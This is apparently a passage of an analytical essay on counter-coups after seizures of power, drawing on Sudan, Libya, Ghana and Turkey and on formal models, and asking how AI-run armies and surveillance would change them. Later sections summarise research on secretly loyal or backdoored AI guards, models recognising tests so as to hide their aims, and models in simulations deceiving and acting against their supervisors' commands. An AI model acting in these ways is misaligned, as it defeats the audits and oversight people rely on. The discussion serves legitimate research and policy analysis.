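Colonel Gaafar Nimeiry and a group calling themselves the Free Officers took power in Sudan on 25 May 1969 and governed through a Revolutionary Command Council. Nimeiry at first relied on the support of the Sudanese Communist Party, then one of the strongest in the Arab world, and some council members were close to it. On 16 November 1970 he dismissed three of these members from the council and their other posts: Lieutenant Colonel Babikir al-Nur, Major Faruq Hamadallah and Major Hashim al-Atta.

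Al-Atta launched his coup on the afternoon of 19 July 1971. His supporters, who included the commander of the presidential guard, seized Khartoum and took Nimeiry prisoner. They named al-Nur as head of a new ruling council, but he and Hamadallah were in London, and Libya forced down the airliner that was bringing them home. On 22 July troops loyal to Nimeiry, many of them from tank units, retook the capital and restored him to power. The government executed al-Atta the next day and al-Nur and Hamadallah, the other two dismissed officers, within the week.

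Sudduth cites the case in support of her theory, but her short account compresses the timeline. She places the dismissals "a few months" after Nimeiry took power, although they came almost eighteen months after. Al-Atta then waited another eight months before attempting his coup. She also says the coup failed because loyal forces immediately fought back, but the plotters held the capital and Nimeiry for three days.

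The corrected dates still fit part of her argument. Nimeiry removed some of his original partners within two years and survived, and the plotters could not win over enough of the army to hold on to power. But the three officers remained dangerous after their dismissal. Al-Atta could still call on armed men, even in the unit that was supposed to protect Nimeiry. Besides competing for power, the communists and Nimeiry disagreed about the party's independence and his plan for a federation with Egypt and Libya.

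Nimeiry came out of the episode stronger. Later in 1971 he won a plebiscite that made him president, and he dissolved the council through which the officers had shared power. He stayed in office until 1985.

*The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, finds that dictators often concentrated power in their own hands soon after a failed coup. It uses data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010 and measures how far one person controlled matters such as appointments and the security forces. The paper argues that a failed coup exposes disloyal factions and gives the ruler a motive to act. It also frightens the remaining insiders into accepting his measures and can make another coup look hopeless.

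Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in September 1969 and ruled through a council of twelve officers whose membership hardly changed for several years. In 1975 a faction of the council joined other officers in a failed coup. Gaddafi cut the council to five members and abolished it in 1977. Men from his tribe, and later his family, took over sensitive posts in the army and security services.

An opposing view is that a ruler who survives a coup may share power more widely, to remove the grievances behind it. Timoneda and colleagues reply that this would also make it easier for his rivals to organise against him. A harder problem for their argument is that power grabs can provoke coups, in which case some of the later concentration of power would have happened anyway. They try to account for this by comparing each country that had a failed coup with a weighted combination of similar countries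 that had none. They also examine failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars, which usually come from outside the regime, and find no comparable rise in the concentration of power after either.

### What partners can threaten once machines hold the weapons

Al-Atta was dangerous because soldiers would follow him. AI monitoring might have warned Nimeiry about the plot, but Nimeiry would have had just as much reason to break his promises, so monitoring alone does not change the commitment problem. In a force that mixes soldiers and machines, each partner loses bargaining power as machines replace the units that answer to him, and he commands nobody once replacement is nearly total.

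A partner in that position could still threaten to reveal damaging secrets, appeal to a foreign government, sabotage equipment or withhold knowledge the ruler needs. He might also try to kill the ruler, but the ruler's death would not give the partner control of the state unless the machines then accepted orders from him or an ally.

Suppose first that a president takes power alone, with an automated army that already obeys only him. He needed no partners, so he has made no promises to share power and has no disappointed allies to fear. AI then removes the commitment problem as a cause of counter-coups, but only as long as he alone controls the army. If he let a deputy direct it while he slept or was ill, the deputy could overthrow him.

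Davidson and colleagues fear that a leader who started with human supporters could later replace them all with loyal AI. That would shrink the ruling coalition to one person. Acemoglu's model helps explain why this might happen. Three partners with power of 3, 4 and 5 are safe from one another because each has his own forces. If machines replaced all those forces and one partner controlled the machines, he would have power of 12 and the others none, so he could throw them out without anyone's agreement.

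But that result assumes that one partner already has control. Davidson and colleagues repeatedly refer to a seizure by "a single person or small group", and the members of a small group would have to decide who commands the machines. In Sudan, Hamadallah was interior minister until Nimeiry dismissed him. If the council had installed an automated police force in its first year, he would have been an obvious person to run it. Control of such a force might be more useful to a partner than the regiment he had lost.

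This suggests that AI would instead move the quarrel to the few people who direct the systems. There would be fewer possible plotters than in an army, and each would need fewer followers. Each would also have more to gain. Francois and colleagues' safe dates exist because a minister who seizes power inherits a fragile regime. If the winner could instead count on an army that would keep him in office for life, ministers would have more reason to take the leadership and less reason to stay loyal to a ruler who would soon not need them. Some of the people whom Francois and colleagues expect to be safe might then become dangerous.

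AI-run security could first cause fighting among those who seized power and later prevent it. The group might fight over control of the AI systems until one member won, and the winner would then have no partners left to fear. The fight matters more to a new ruler than the later safety, because it would come early, before anyone had secure control.

### Whether partners could share control

Partners who foresaw this fight might agree to share administrator access from the start. Who could exclude whom would then depend on the rule for giving orders.

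| Who can direct the machines | What partners could do to one another | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One partner | He could remove all the others | The others depend on his goodwill |
| Any partner, acting alone | Each could lock out the rest | Whoever moves first wins, so everyone has a reason to hurry |
| A majority | Two out of three could remove the third | The minority has no protection |
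| All of them together | Nobody could use the machines against a partner | One absent or unwilling partner can block every order, even during an uprising |

Majority control of the machines could be less stable than the old balance between armed men. In Acemoglu's example, the weakest partner refuses to help remove the strongest because he knows that he would be next. Suppose instead that three partners each hold one key to the machines, and any order requires two keys. If two of them remove the third, each survivor holds one of the two remaining keys, so neither can use the machines against the other. Two partners can therefore remove the third without either fearing that he will be next.

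If the army could act only with every partner's consent, no partner could use it against the others. But a new regime may have to respond to a revolt within hours, and each partner would gain a lot of leverage from being able to block that response. The group would be tempted to make an exception for emergencies, which would give the advantage to whoever could declare an emergency.

Any of these rules would also need protection against quiet changes. Other insiders usually notice when a ruler dismisses a general, because generals hold public posts. But a change to the list of people whose orders a machine accepts might be visible only to those who can inspect the system. Sudduth's objection that power grabs are usually public would then be much weaker, and the partners, like Svolik's allies, would have to interpret ambiguous signs. If all the partners could inspect every change, however,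 a ruler could no longer take power gradually without their knowledge.

### Whether AI could make promises binding

AI might also address the commitment problem directly. The partners could instruct the machines to refuse any order against a council member, and any change to this instruction, unless the whole council approved. The ruler could still give every other order alone, so he could respond quickly to a revolt. His partners would not need to trust him, as long as they trusted the machines to follow the instruction.

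Ruling parties have sometimes made a dictator's promise to share power credible. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that this happens when the party effectively controls access to political positions and everyone expects it to last. The dictator also benefits, because allies who trust the promise are less likely to conspire against him. Officers who have just seized power rarely have such a party, and building one takes time. If an automated army were already in place, its owners could in principle instruct it to enforce a power-sharing agreement much sooner than they could build a party.

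The partners would need to be sure that the instruction was in force and that nobody had kept a way around it. Few colonels or ministers could check this themselves, so most would have to rely on technicians, whom the ruler might have chosen. A partner who suspected a hidden exception would be no better off than one who suspected an ordinary lie.

Another limit would remain even with better engineering. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that councils, parties and parliaments can sustain power-sharing in a dictatorship only while the ruler's allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Nimeiry dissolved his council once the officers who might have resisted were dead or defeated. Allies with enough force to punish a ruler for breaking a promise to share power could also use that force in a counter-coup. Machines could enforce the promise instead, but they would have to disobey the ruler when he ordered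 them to break it.

An army that enforced the bargain between the ruler and his partners could make a counter-coup less likely by giving the partners less reason to attempt one. The original argument, however, assumes an army that obeys only the ruler. A ruler who meant to cheat his partners would prefer that kind of army, so the partners would have to insist on the safeguard while they still commanded their own troops.

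## Uncertain loyalty, of officers and of AI systems

When al-Atta's men arrested Nimeiry in July 1971, the commander of the presidential guard was on their side. Nimeiry is unlikely to have kept him in that post if he had known. An officer's loyalty is private information. He has a much better idea than the ruler of what he would do in a coup, but the ruler still has to give him weapons.

Officers' behaviour is a weak guide to their loyalty. An officer who supports the ruler turns up for duty, praises him and reports colleagues who grumble. An officer who is waiting for a chance to overthrow him has good reason to do the same, and harsher punishments for disloyalty strengthen that reason. Having joined the seizure of power is also weak evidence of loyalty. Some officers joined because they believed in it and others because it was winning, and afterwards nearly all of them will claim to have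 believed in it.

### Why supporters and waiting officers look alike

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this kind of pretence preference falsification. A person engages in it when the political preference he conveys in public differs from the one he would express in a secret ballot. Kuran, an economist, treats the choice as a balance between two considerations:

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

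Here x is the person's private preference and y is the position he takes in public. R is what he gains or loses from other people's reactions, and it rises with the number of people who publicly take the same side. N is the value he places on his own integrity, and it falls as y moves away from x. He takes whichever public position gives the higher total.

An example with invented numbers shows what this means for a ruler. Let x run from 0, for an officer wholly in favour of the ruler, to 1, for an officer wholly against him. Let S be the share of officers whom he expects to oppose the ruler openly. Siding with the ruler brings him 10 × (1 − S) points in rewards and siding with the opposition brings 10 × S. Integrity is worth up to 4 points, depending on how closely his public position matches his private one. He will then come out against the ruler when

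10S + 4x > 10(1 − S) + 4(1 − x), which simplifies to S > 0.7 − 0.4x

Suppose an officer who hates the ruler will change sides once he expects 30 per cent of his colleagues to do so, an indifferent officer at 50 per cent, and a sincere supporter at 70 per cent. As long as all three expect fewer than 30 per cent to change sides, they behave identically. The question of whether an officer is loyal may also have no yes-or-no answer, because even the sincere supporter would desert a ruler who looked certain to lose.

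Kuran was writing about mass revolutions and explicitly sets aside coups that only replace one group of leaders with another. He also assumes that people ignore the effect of their own choice because no individual has much influence on the outcome. That assumption does not fit the commander of a palace guard, who might decide the outcome of a coup by himself and would therefore also consider what sort of government would follow. But officers have at least as strong a reason as ordinary citizens to hide their views, since a ruler has more to fear from them and watches them more closely.

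Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah went into exile, the CIA concluded that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted as late as the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. If Kuran is right, better spying would not have changed these forecasts much. Many of the people who later turned on the Shah had no plan in 1977 for spies to discover, and would act only when they saw others acting.

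He also suggests why revolutionary governments so often persecute people who risked their lives for the revolution. The new leaders remember how quickly support for the old regime collapsed, and they fear that a movement against them would spread just as fast. A ruler might therefore purge officers without finding any traitors among them, because he cannot tell who would become one.

### The danger of a capable guard

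Uncertainty about loyalty also affects whom a ruler appoints. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, an enemy of the dictator tries to win over one of his close aides. A capable aide is better at judging whether the enemy is strong enough to win, so he can change sides when it is safe. An aide with poor judgement risks joining a plot that fails, so he does better to stay loyal. A capable aide is therefore more dangerous than a mediocre one, even if he likes the dictator just as much.

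Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plotter approaches the commander of the palace guard. With the commander's help, a quarter of such plots would succeed and the rest would fail. He gains 10 by joining a plot that succeeds and loses 8 by joining one that fails. If he cannot tell which plots would succeed, he would lose 3.5 on average by joining (0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 8 = −3.5), so he always refuses. If he can tell, he joins the quarter that would succeed.

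The capable commander is also better at his job. Suppose the ruler has a 2 per cent chance each year of falling to an outside attack with the capable man commanding the guard, and a 6 per cent chance with the mediocre one. If p is the chance that a plotter approaches the commander in a given year, the ruler's total risk is roughly 2 per cent plus p/4 with the capable commander and 6 per cent with the mediocre one. The risks are equal when p is 16 per cent. A secure ruler who faces few plots should therefore choose the capable man, while a new ruler surrounded by enemies should choose the mediocre one, even though he probably needs a good guard more.

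The ruler has limited power to change the commander's incentives. Egorov and Sonin point out that rewards depend on the ruler's willingness to keep his promises, and that he can punish a traitor only if he survives. The threat of execution therefore does little to deter a commander who knows that the plot will succeed.

*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the model's two authors, calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. The model also has the aide help somebody else take power, whereas a former partner who stages a counter-coup usually wants power for himself. Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a newer model in which the aide can try to take the dictator's place.

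If Egorov and Sonin are right, AI could make human officers less reliable. A mediocre commander could ask a good AI adviser which plots were likely to succeed, so the commander's poor judgement would no longer protect the ruler.

### What monitoring could find

In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran said that upheavals would surprise no one if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. With AI monitoring, a ruler would be trying to infer those preferences from messages, movements, payments and contacts.

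Software that reads messages directly has one clear advantage over older methods of surveillance, which is that it would need far fewer people. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, note that East Germany had about one spy for every 66 citizens, and that a regime building such a system had to cultivate the loyalty of thousands of people. A new ruler has no time to do that, and he has as much reason to doubt his informers as his officers.

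The software could detect that a colonel had begun meeting two battalion commanders late at night, or that money had reached his brother's account, but it would have more trouble inferring whether he was plotting. Colonels have to meet battalion commanders, and planning an exercise leaves much the same records as planning a coup. The system will make mistakes, and because plotters are rare, even a low error rate could mean that most of the officers it flags are loyal.

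In a hypothetical army of 2,000 officers, ten are plotting. The system flags 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other officers. These figures are all invented and are favourable to the system.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not plotting | 40 | 1,950 | 1,990 |
| All officers | 49 | 1,951 | 2,000 |

Only nine of the 49 flagged officers, or 18 per cent, are plotters. A ruler who arrested all 49 would lose 40 innocent officers, and their friends would learn that loyal service did not protect officers from arrest. If he ran the system every month and its mistakes were independent from month to month, it would wrongly flag about 430 officers at least once in the first year.

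A ruler need not act on the first alarm. If he put the 49 officers through a second check with the same error rates, it would flag about eight of the nine plotters and one of the others. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. An officer flagged for often visiting his cousin in the tank regiment will be just as suspect under any other system that counts those visits. Human investigators could ask him about the cousin, but then the ruler would have to trust the investigators.

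Low error rates would also be hard to achieve. The system would have few known plotters to learn from, and these may include the new ruler himself and his friends. The next plotters can study how he seized power and avoid leaving the same traces.

Officers will also adapt to the monitoring. Before it begins, an officer's private messages may show what he really thinks. Once he knows that the ruler reads them, he will fill them with praise. In Kuran's terms, monitoring turns private statements into public ones, which people have more reason to falsify. Secret monitoring would avoid this for a time, but a ruler who keeps arresting people over their messages cannot keep it secret for long.

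Even a perfect version of the system would leave the ruler uncertain about who would defend him. The 1,990 officers who are not plotting include everyone who would join a coup once it looked likely to succeed. Officers of this kind have sent no incriminating messages because they have not yet decided what to do. Monitoring can help the ruler find active plotters, and it may deter others from plotting by making it dangerous to talk, but he would learn much less from it about who is loyal.

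Whoever reads the results also learns which officers are unhappy. A security chief with that knowledge is well placed to judge whether a plot would succeed, and in Egorov and Sonin's model, that ability is what makes an aide dangerous.

### What research on digital repression has found

There is little research on whether monitoring prevents coups. Frantz and colleagues compared dictatorships from 2001 to 2017 using expert ratings of six forms of digital repression, such as censoring social media, monitoring it and shutting down the internet. They found that more digital repression lowered the risk of protest. Regimes that used more of it also tended to last longer, but this difference was small and could have been due to chance.

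None of the six ratings measures how closely a government watches its own officers. The paper discusses monitoring of insiders, but its example is the Chinese Communist Party, which often leaves up posts about local corruption to see how local officials are performing. That may help the party find corrupt or incompetent officials, but it would not reveal a competent one who was planning to overthrow the leadership.

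Coups have become a less common way for dictatorships to end. According to Frantz and colleagues, coups ended about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9 per cent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. The share that fell to protests rose from 16 to 23 per cent. Digital monitoring spread in the same years, but other things changed too, and the figures do not show that monitoring caused the shift. The figures also cover only regimes that fell, so they leave out reshuffling coups, the kind that former partners usually stage.

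Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, focus on threats from political elites, which they say earlier work neglected. In 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014, rulers were more likely to stay in power where their regimes used more online disinformation. They argue that disinformation helps a ruler justify purges and deters rivals from organising. But they measured survival in office, which depends on more than coups, and disinformation can justify a purge without helping the ruler decide whom to purge.

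Digital repression of ordinary citizens might prevent some coups indirectly. Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy, Part II* quotes a study of Africa and Latin America by Christian Davenport, Babak Rezaee Daryakenari and Reed Wood, who argue that rulers are vulnerable to a coup when their repression seems weaker than a challenge would normally call for. If monitoring stops protests from starting, officers have fewer occasions to conclude that the ruler is weak, so he would be safer even if he knew no more about their loyalty.

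Monitoring might also lead him into a mistake. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a framework for studying digital dictatorship, cites Xu Xu's (2020) finding that digital surveillance lets dictators target repression more precisely and spend less on buying support. A new ruler who relied on surveillance in this way might stop paying officers who appeared harmless, which would give any who had merely been waiting a reason to act against him.

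### Whether loyalty can be built in

Replacing officers with AI seems to avoid these difficulties. Davidson and colleagues contrast human personnel, whose loyalty a leader has to earn and keep, with an AI workforce that could be built to be loyal to one person from the start. Such a system would have no private preference to conceal. The ruler also wouldn't have to settle for a mediocre guard, since competence is dangerous only in a guard who might gain from changing sides.

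But whoever builds an AI guard might make it secretly loyal to himself or to a third party. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also be able to install a secret loyalty. An executive who had replaced his researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors until some of them were running an army. Few people who seize power could train an advanced AI system themselves, so most would have to get their guards from a foreign supplier or from the government they had overthrown.

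In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that existing AI deception was basic and easy to discover, and that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing would be very difficult. They expected planting such loyalties to become easier as AI took over AI development, but they also expected detection methods to improve, and they were unsure which side would gain more. Auditors might fail for practical reasons, such as the company having much better AI than they did or refusing to show them how it had trained the system.

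A secret loyalty would lead a system to serve its hidden master flexibly in many situations, while a backdoor produces abnormal behaviour only in response to a few chosen inputs. The difference may not matter much to a ruler, because a backdoor that made the palace guard stand aside for one hour could end his rule.

The trade-off between loyalty and competence could also return in a new form, because a more capable AI system might be better at hiding whom it serves. A ruler who feared this might prefer a simpler system that his technicians understood, even if plotters could fool it more easily.

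#### A guard that follows the law

The ruler's guard may also obey the law rather than him. Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to obey leaders slavishly by default, because developers will be under pressure to make them follow laws and ethical rules, especially in government and the armed forces. They worry that leaders will overcome this pressure. A law-abiding guard is a particular problem for someone who has just seized power, because he broke the law to do so. A system that the previous government installed might treat his first order as illegal.

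It is also unclear what such a system would do in a counter-coup. When Traoré moved against Damiba in September 2022, neither man had won an election and Damiba had already suspended the constitution once, so a system instructed to obey the lawful authorities would have had trouble identifying them. Davidson and colleagues think militaries are more likely to deploy systems that nobody has trained on coup attempts than systems trained to take part in them, so the systems' behaviour in a coup may be hard to predict. They add that AI systems usually have less context than people and are easier to fool. A plotter might convince an AI palace guard that the ruler had resigned.

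An AI guard that refused illegal orders from everyone could still be useful to a ruler. It would refuse a plotter's order to storm the palace, and it might defend the building against armed attack, even if it would not arrest the ruler's critics. The ruler would be safer from his officers than with a human guard that might join them. But he could not use it to purge those officers, and a new ruler may want that more than protection.

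#### A guard with aims of its own

A system might also disobey because its training had given it aims that nobody intended. Davidson and colleagues compare this with secret loyalty, because in both cases the system hides what it is trying to do, though only a secret loyalty is put there deliberately. A ruler could find an accidental aim harder to guard against, since there is no rival or foreign government behind it to watch or bribe.

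*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which language models played military and political decision-makers. In one set, published in 2025, models deceived others without being told to and sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Models that were better at reasoning were not safer. Developers have since replaced the models tested, and a model playing a part in an invented crisis may not behave as it would when guarding a building. Still, the experiments show that models instructed to obey a superior did not always do so.

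### What audits and tests can establish

Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with arms control. A treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned one of two missiles that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, and experts on both sides could accept the result. No comparable measurement exists for the aims of an AI system. Researchers are developing methods to work out what happens inside such systems, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

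Audits can find some hidden aims. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an experiment in which they gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate the model. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. This supports Davidson and colleagues' view that auditors need to see more than a system's outward behaviour. However, someone who planted a secret loyalty would be trying to make the audit fail, which was not the purpose of Marks and colleagues' experiment.

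Tests of behaviour are also less reliable if a system can recognise them. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A system with this ability and a hidden aim might behave well in every test, just as a disloyal officer acts loyally when the ruler is watching.

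Running more tests does not solve this. Suppose a ruler starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that his AI guard is disloyal. He believes that half of all disloyal systems would recognise a simulated coup and behave perfectly, while the other half would give themselves away. If the guard passes, the chance that it is disloyal is

0.025 / (0.025 + 0.95) ≈ 2.6 per cent

His suspicion has fallen by about half. Another thousand simulations of the same kind would not lower it further, because any system that could fail them would already have failed. To learn more, he would need a simulation that the guard could not tell from a real coup, or evidence from the guard's internal workings.

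### Whether a ruler would know more about an AI guard than about a colonel

There are good reasons to think a ruler could judge an AI guard's loyalty better than a colonel's. He can put the AI through a simulated coup, erase its memory and try again with a larger bribe or a different plotter, whereas a colonel would recognize a repeated test and might resent it. Engineers can also examine the AI's training records and some of its internal workings, while nobody can inspect a colonel's mind. Whatever the ruler learns about one copy of the AI should also apply to the others, although a hidden flaw would affect them all at once.

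A colonel's loyalty can also change without warning, after a missed promotion or the arrest of a cousin. An AI guard has no career or relatives to worry about. If an audit correctly establishes its loyalty and its software stays the same, the result should stay valid for longer than a similar judgment about a colonel, at least until the guard meets a situation unlike any in its tests.

On the other hand, a ruler knows a lot about how money, fear, ambition and family ties affect colonels, often because he was one himself. He may have served with a particular colonel for twenty years and seen how he behaved during the seizure, when supporting the losing side could have got him killed. The colonel could not have mistaken the seizure for an exercise, so the ruler learned whom he supported that day. Such evidence can soon go out of date, however. Traoré supported Damiba's seizure of power in January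 2022 and overthrew him that September.

He has no such experience with an AI guard. Unless he is an engineer, he cannot judge the evidence himself and has to believe the people who audited the system, so his doubt about the guard becomes doubt about them. The auditors are fewer than his officers and probably have no troops, so he could watch them more closely, but he would also find it harder to tell whether they were doing their jobs honestly.

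The right answer depends on whether the ruler has access to the system and to engineers he has reason to trust. If he has both, and enough time for a thorough audit, he could know more about an AI guard than any past ruler knew about his officers. An officer who has just taken power with a few battalions has neither, and would probably know less about an AI guard bought from abroad than about the colonels who helped him. The head of an AI company who seized power with its systems would be much better placed to judge their loyalty, unless one of his own engineers had planted a loyalty in them before he did.

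## How officers coordinate a revolt, and whether AI can stop them

An officer who wants to overthrow a new ruler usually needs other officers to join him, or at least stay out of the way. Even if they all dislike the ruler, they may still defend him because each expects the others to. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), treats this problem as the key to why some coups succeed and others fail. He compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He also used hundreds of hours of interviews to reconstruct seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

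### Why officers back the likely winner

Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so has to guess what that will be. Some other scholars treat a coup as a battle, which the side with more force or better tactics wins. Others treat it as a violent election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

Suppose officer A prefers the ruler and officer B prefers the plotters, but neither wants to fight the other. If both back the ruler, A gains 2 and B gains 1. If both back the plotters, A gains 1 and B gains 2. If they choose opposite sides, neither gains anything. A should back the plotters, even though he prefers the ruler, if he thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to back them.

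Officers in Ghana described their choices in much this way. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) reports that most of them told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They said they chose the likely winner, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, political scientist Beth Rabinowitz's review in The Strategy Bridge, adds that officers did not want to sacrifice their men to a lost cause, which helps to explain why most coups kill few people. These interviews should be read with some caution, since an officer who backed the losing side has good reason to say later that he was only protecting his men.

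The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence against the battle theory. The plotters had the support of the senior officers and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who led the resistance. Yeltsin's side spread claims that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament building.

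Orbach thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing political beliefs. In February 1936 junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied central Tokyo, and some undecided officers considered joining them until Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to crush the revolt. His order partly fits Singh's theory, because it let every officer predict what the others would probably do. But it had that effect only because the officers regarded the emperor as divine, and a man who seized power a few months ago cannot count on similar reverence.

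### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose three battalion commanders each receive a private letter saying that the other two will move against the ruler at midnight. Each knows the plan, but none can be sure that the others received their letters or believed them, so each has a reason to stay in barracks. If they had all heard the plan in the same room, each would at least know that the others had heard it too.

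In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders together and announce that everyone present has agreed to a coup. Officers who had agreed to nothing see that nobody is objecting and conclude that the others are in favour. Davidson argues that a tenth of an army could seize power in a similar way even if most of the rest preferred the old ruler, as long as the rest did not know their own numbers.

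A broadcast can do for a whole army what the meeting does for its commanders. Singh explained in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that plotters should announce that they have already won. Commanders who believe the announcement will support the plotters, which makes it true. Twitter, he said, is less useful for this because it spreads information privately. Visible control of the capital serves the same purpose as a broadcast. A parliament building has little tactical value, but everyone can see whose soldiers are standing outside it. A general who appears on television also makes the claim of victory more believable, because he would be unlikely to take that risk if he expected to lose.

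The Turkish plotters of July 2016 did this badly. They had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, and they left CNN Türk on the air long enough for President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan to address the country by video call. Rabinowitz treats the case as evidence against Singh, because the plotters had seized the state broadcaster and still lost. Orbach concludes that no single broadcast can decide the outcome in a country with so many channels. But Erdoğan's reply was as public as the plotters' announcement, so officers had no reason to assume that everyone else thought he was finished. The case undermines the rule that whoever holds the television station wins, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that officers act on what they expect from one another.

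### Generals, colonels and lieutenants

Singh classifies coups by their leaders' rank, because rank affects how easily leaders can persuade the rest of the army.

| Level | Leaders | Main advantage | Singh's cases in Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Usually generals | Authority and connections that make the coup look settled | 1975 and 1978, both successful |
| Middle | Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels | Direct command of fighting units | 1967, failed; 1972, successful |
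| Bottom | Enlisted men, sergeants and officers up to captain | Few beyond surprise and the weapons at hand | May 1979, failed; June 1979 and 1981, successful |

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found that among 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, and other officers in 29 per cent. This supports Singh, but not decisively. Elite officers may also succeed because they command more troops, as the battle theory predicts, or because they attempt a coup only when their chances are good.

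Albrecht and colleagues sort officers by political position instead of rank, which makes their figures more useful for studying counter-coups. They count Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt as the work of outsiders, but his 1954 removal of his partner, General Muhammad Naguib, as an elite coup, because by then Nasser sat on the ruling council. A successful seizure of power can therefore turn colonels into insiders, whose coups usually succeed.

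The 1967 attempt in Ghana was a counter-coup against the officers and policemen who had overthrown President Kwame Nkrumah fourteen months earlier. On 17 April Lieutenant Sam Arthur announced over Radio Ghana that he had taken over, according to EAUMF's *NLC member Lt. Gen. Emmanuel Kotoka killed in coup attempt*. His fellow conspirators killed Kotoka, one of the ruling council's leading members. According to a newspaper report reprinted in GhanaWeb's *Here's a rare video of the public execution of the masterminds*, the plotters' arrest was announced only four hours after they claimed victory. Singh classes the attempt as a coup from the middle, although its leaders were lieutenants.

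He argues that the coup nearly succeeded because the broadcast left senior officers too uncertain to resist. Rabinowitz replies that loyalty mattered more than the broadcast, since loyal middle-ranking officers then arrested the plotters. Both points seem right. The broadcast kept some officers from acting, but the few who acted without waiting to see who was winning were enough to stop the coup.

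### How confident an officer has to be

According to Reuters (1967), a firing squad shot Arthur and another lieutenant in front of about 20,000 people after their revolt failed. The risk of such a penalty affects how sure of success an officer must be before he joins.

Suppose that joining a coup pays him 1 if it succeeds and costs him 4 if it fails, while staying out pays 0. If p is the chance of success, he joins when

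p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 > 0, which simplifies to p > 0.8

He therefore needs to think success more than 80 per cent likely. If his loss from failure is 9, he needs more than 90 per cent. For any loss c, the threshold is c/(1 + c). More than doubling the punishment raises the threshold by only ten percentage points, but that halves the risk of failure he will accept, from 20 to 10 per cent.

His estimate of p depends on what he expects others to do. He might put it at 10 per cent if he expects everyone to stay in barracks, and at 95 per cent if he expects everyone to join. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, because officers who expect the coup to fail stay out and make it fail. A broadcast that raises their estimates from 60 to 85 per cent would bring in every officer who faces a cost of 4, but none who face a cost of 9.

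An officer who stays out may also lose something, however, if the plotters win and punish those who failed to help. Suppose he would lose 5. He should then join when p − 4(1 − p) > −5p, which means when p is above 40 per cent. Plotters who make credible threats against neutral officers can therefore attract support long before victory looks certain. The ruler can make the same kind of threat, and officers then have to decide whose punishment they are more likely to face.

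### What officers learn from the last seizure

A recent seizure of power can lower these estimates by showing the new ruler's strength. Sudduth uses this to explain why rulers who took power in a coup at first face a low risk of being removed by another coup. She adds, citing Roessler, that public purges mark rivals as losers and scare off potential supporters.

In her model, a ruler can purge without provoking an immediate coup as long as officers do no worse by waiting. Suppose a coup would have a 20 per cent chance of success now and a 50 per cent chance next year, once officers can coordinate again. The ruler can purge until next year's chance has fallen to 20 per cent. If he goes further, officers do better to act at once.

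But the seizure also shows that coups work, which is one explanation for the coup trap. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports that Singh found the same pattern in his data. Esen's *Civil-Military Relations in Turkey* describes how the junior officers' coup of 1960 served as a model for attempts in 1962 and 1963 and for a plot abandoned in 1971. An LSE student project, *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?*, associates a coup in the past five years with a rise of about ten percentage points in a country's predicted risk, though lasting weaknesses may again account for part of that rise.

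Officers learn from a successful coup that coups work and that the new ruler is strong. The first lesson probably lasts longer, and it applies to the whole country, whoever is in charge. The ruler's former partners may never have believed the second. An officer in a distant garrison saw only that the seizure succeeded, but those who planned it know which battalions hesitated and how close it came to failing. They have also acted together before and know whom to call.

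### Watching officers and cutting them off

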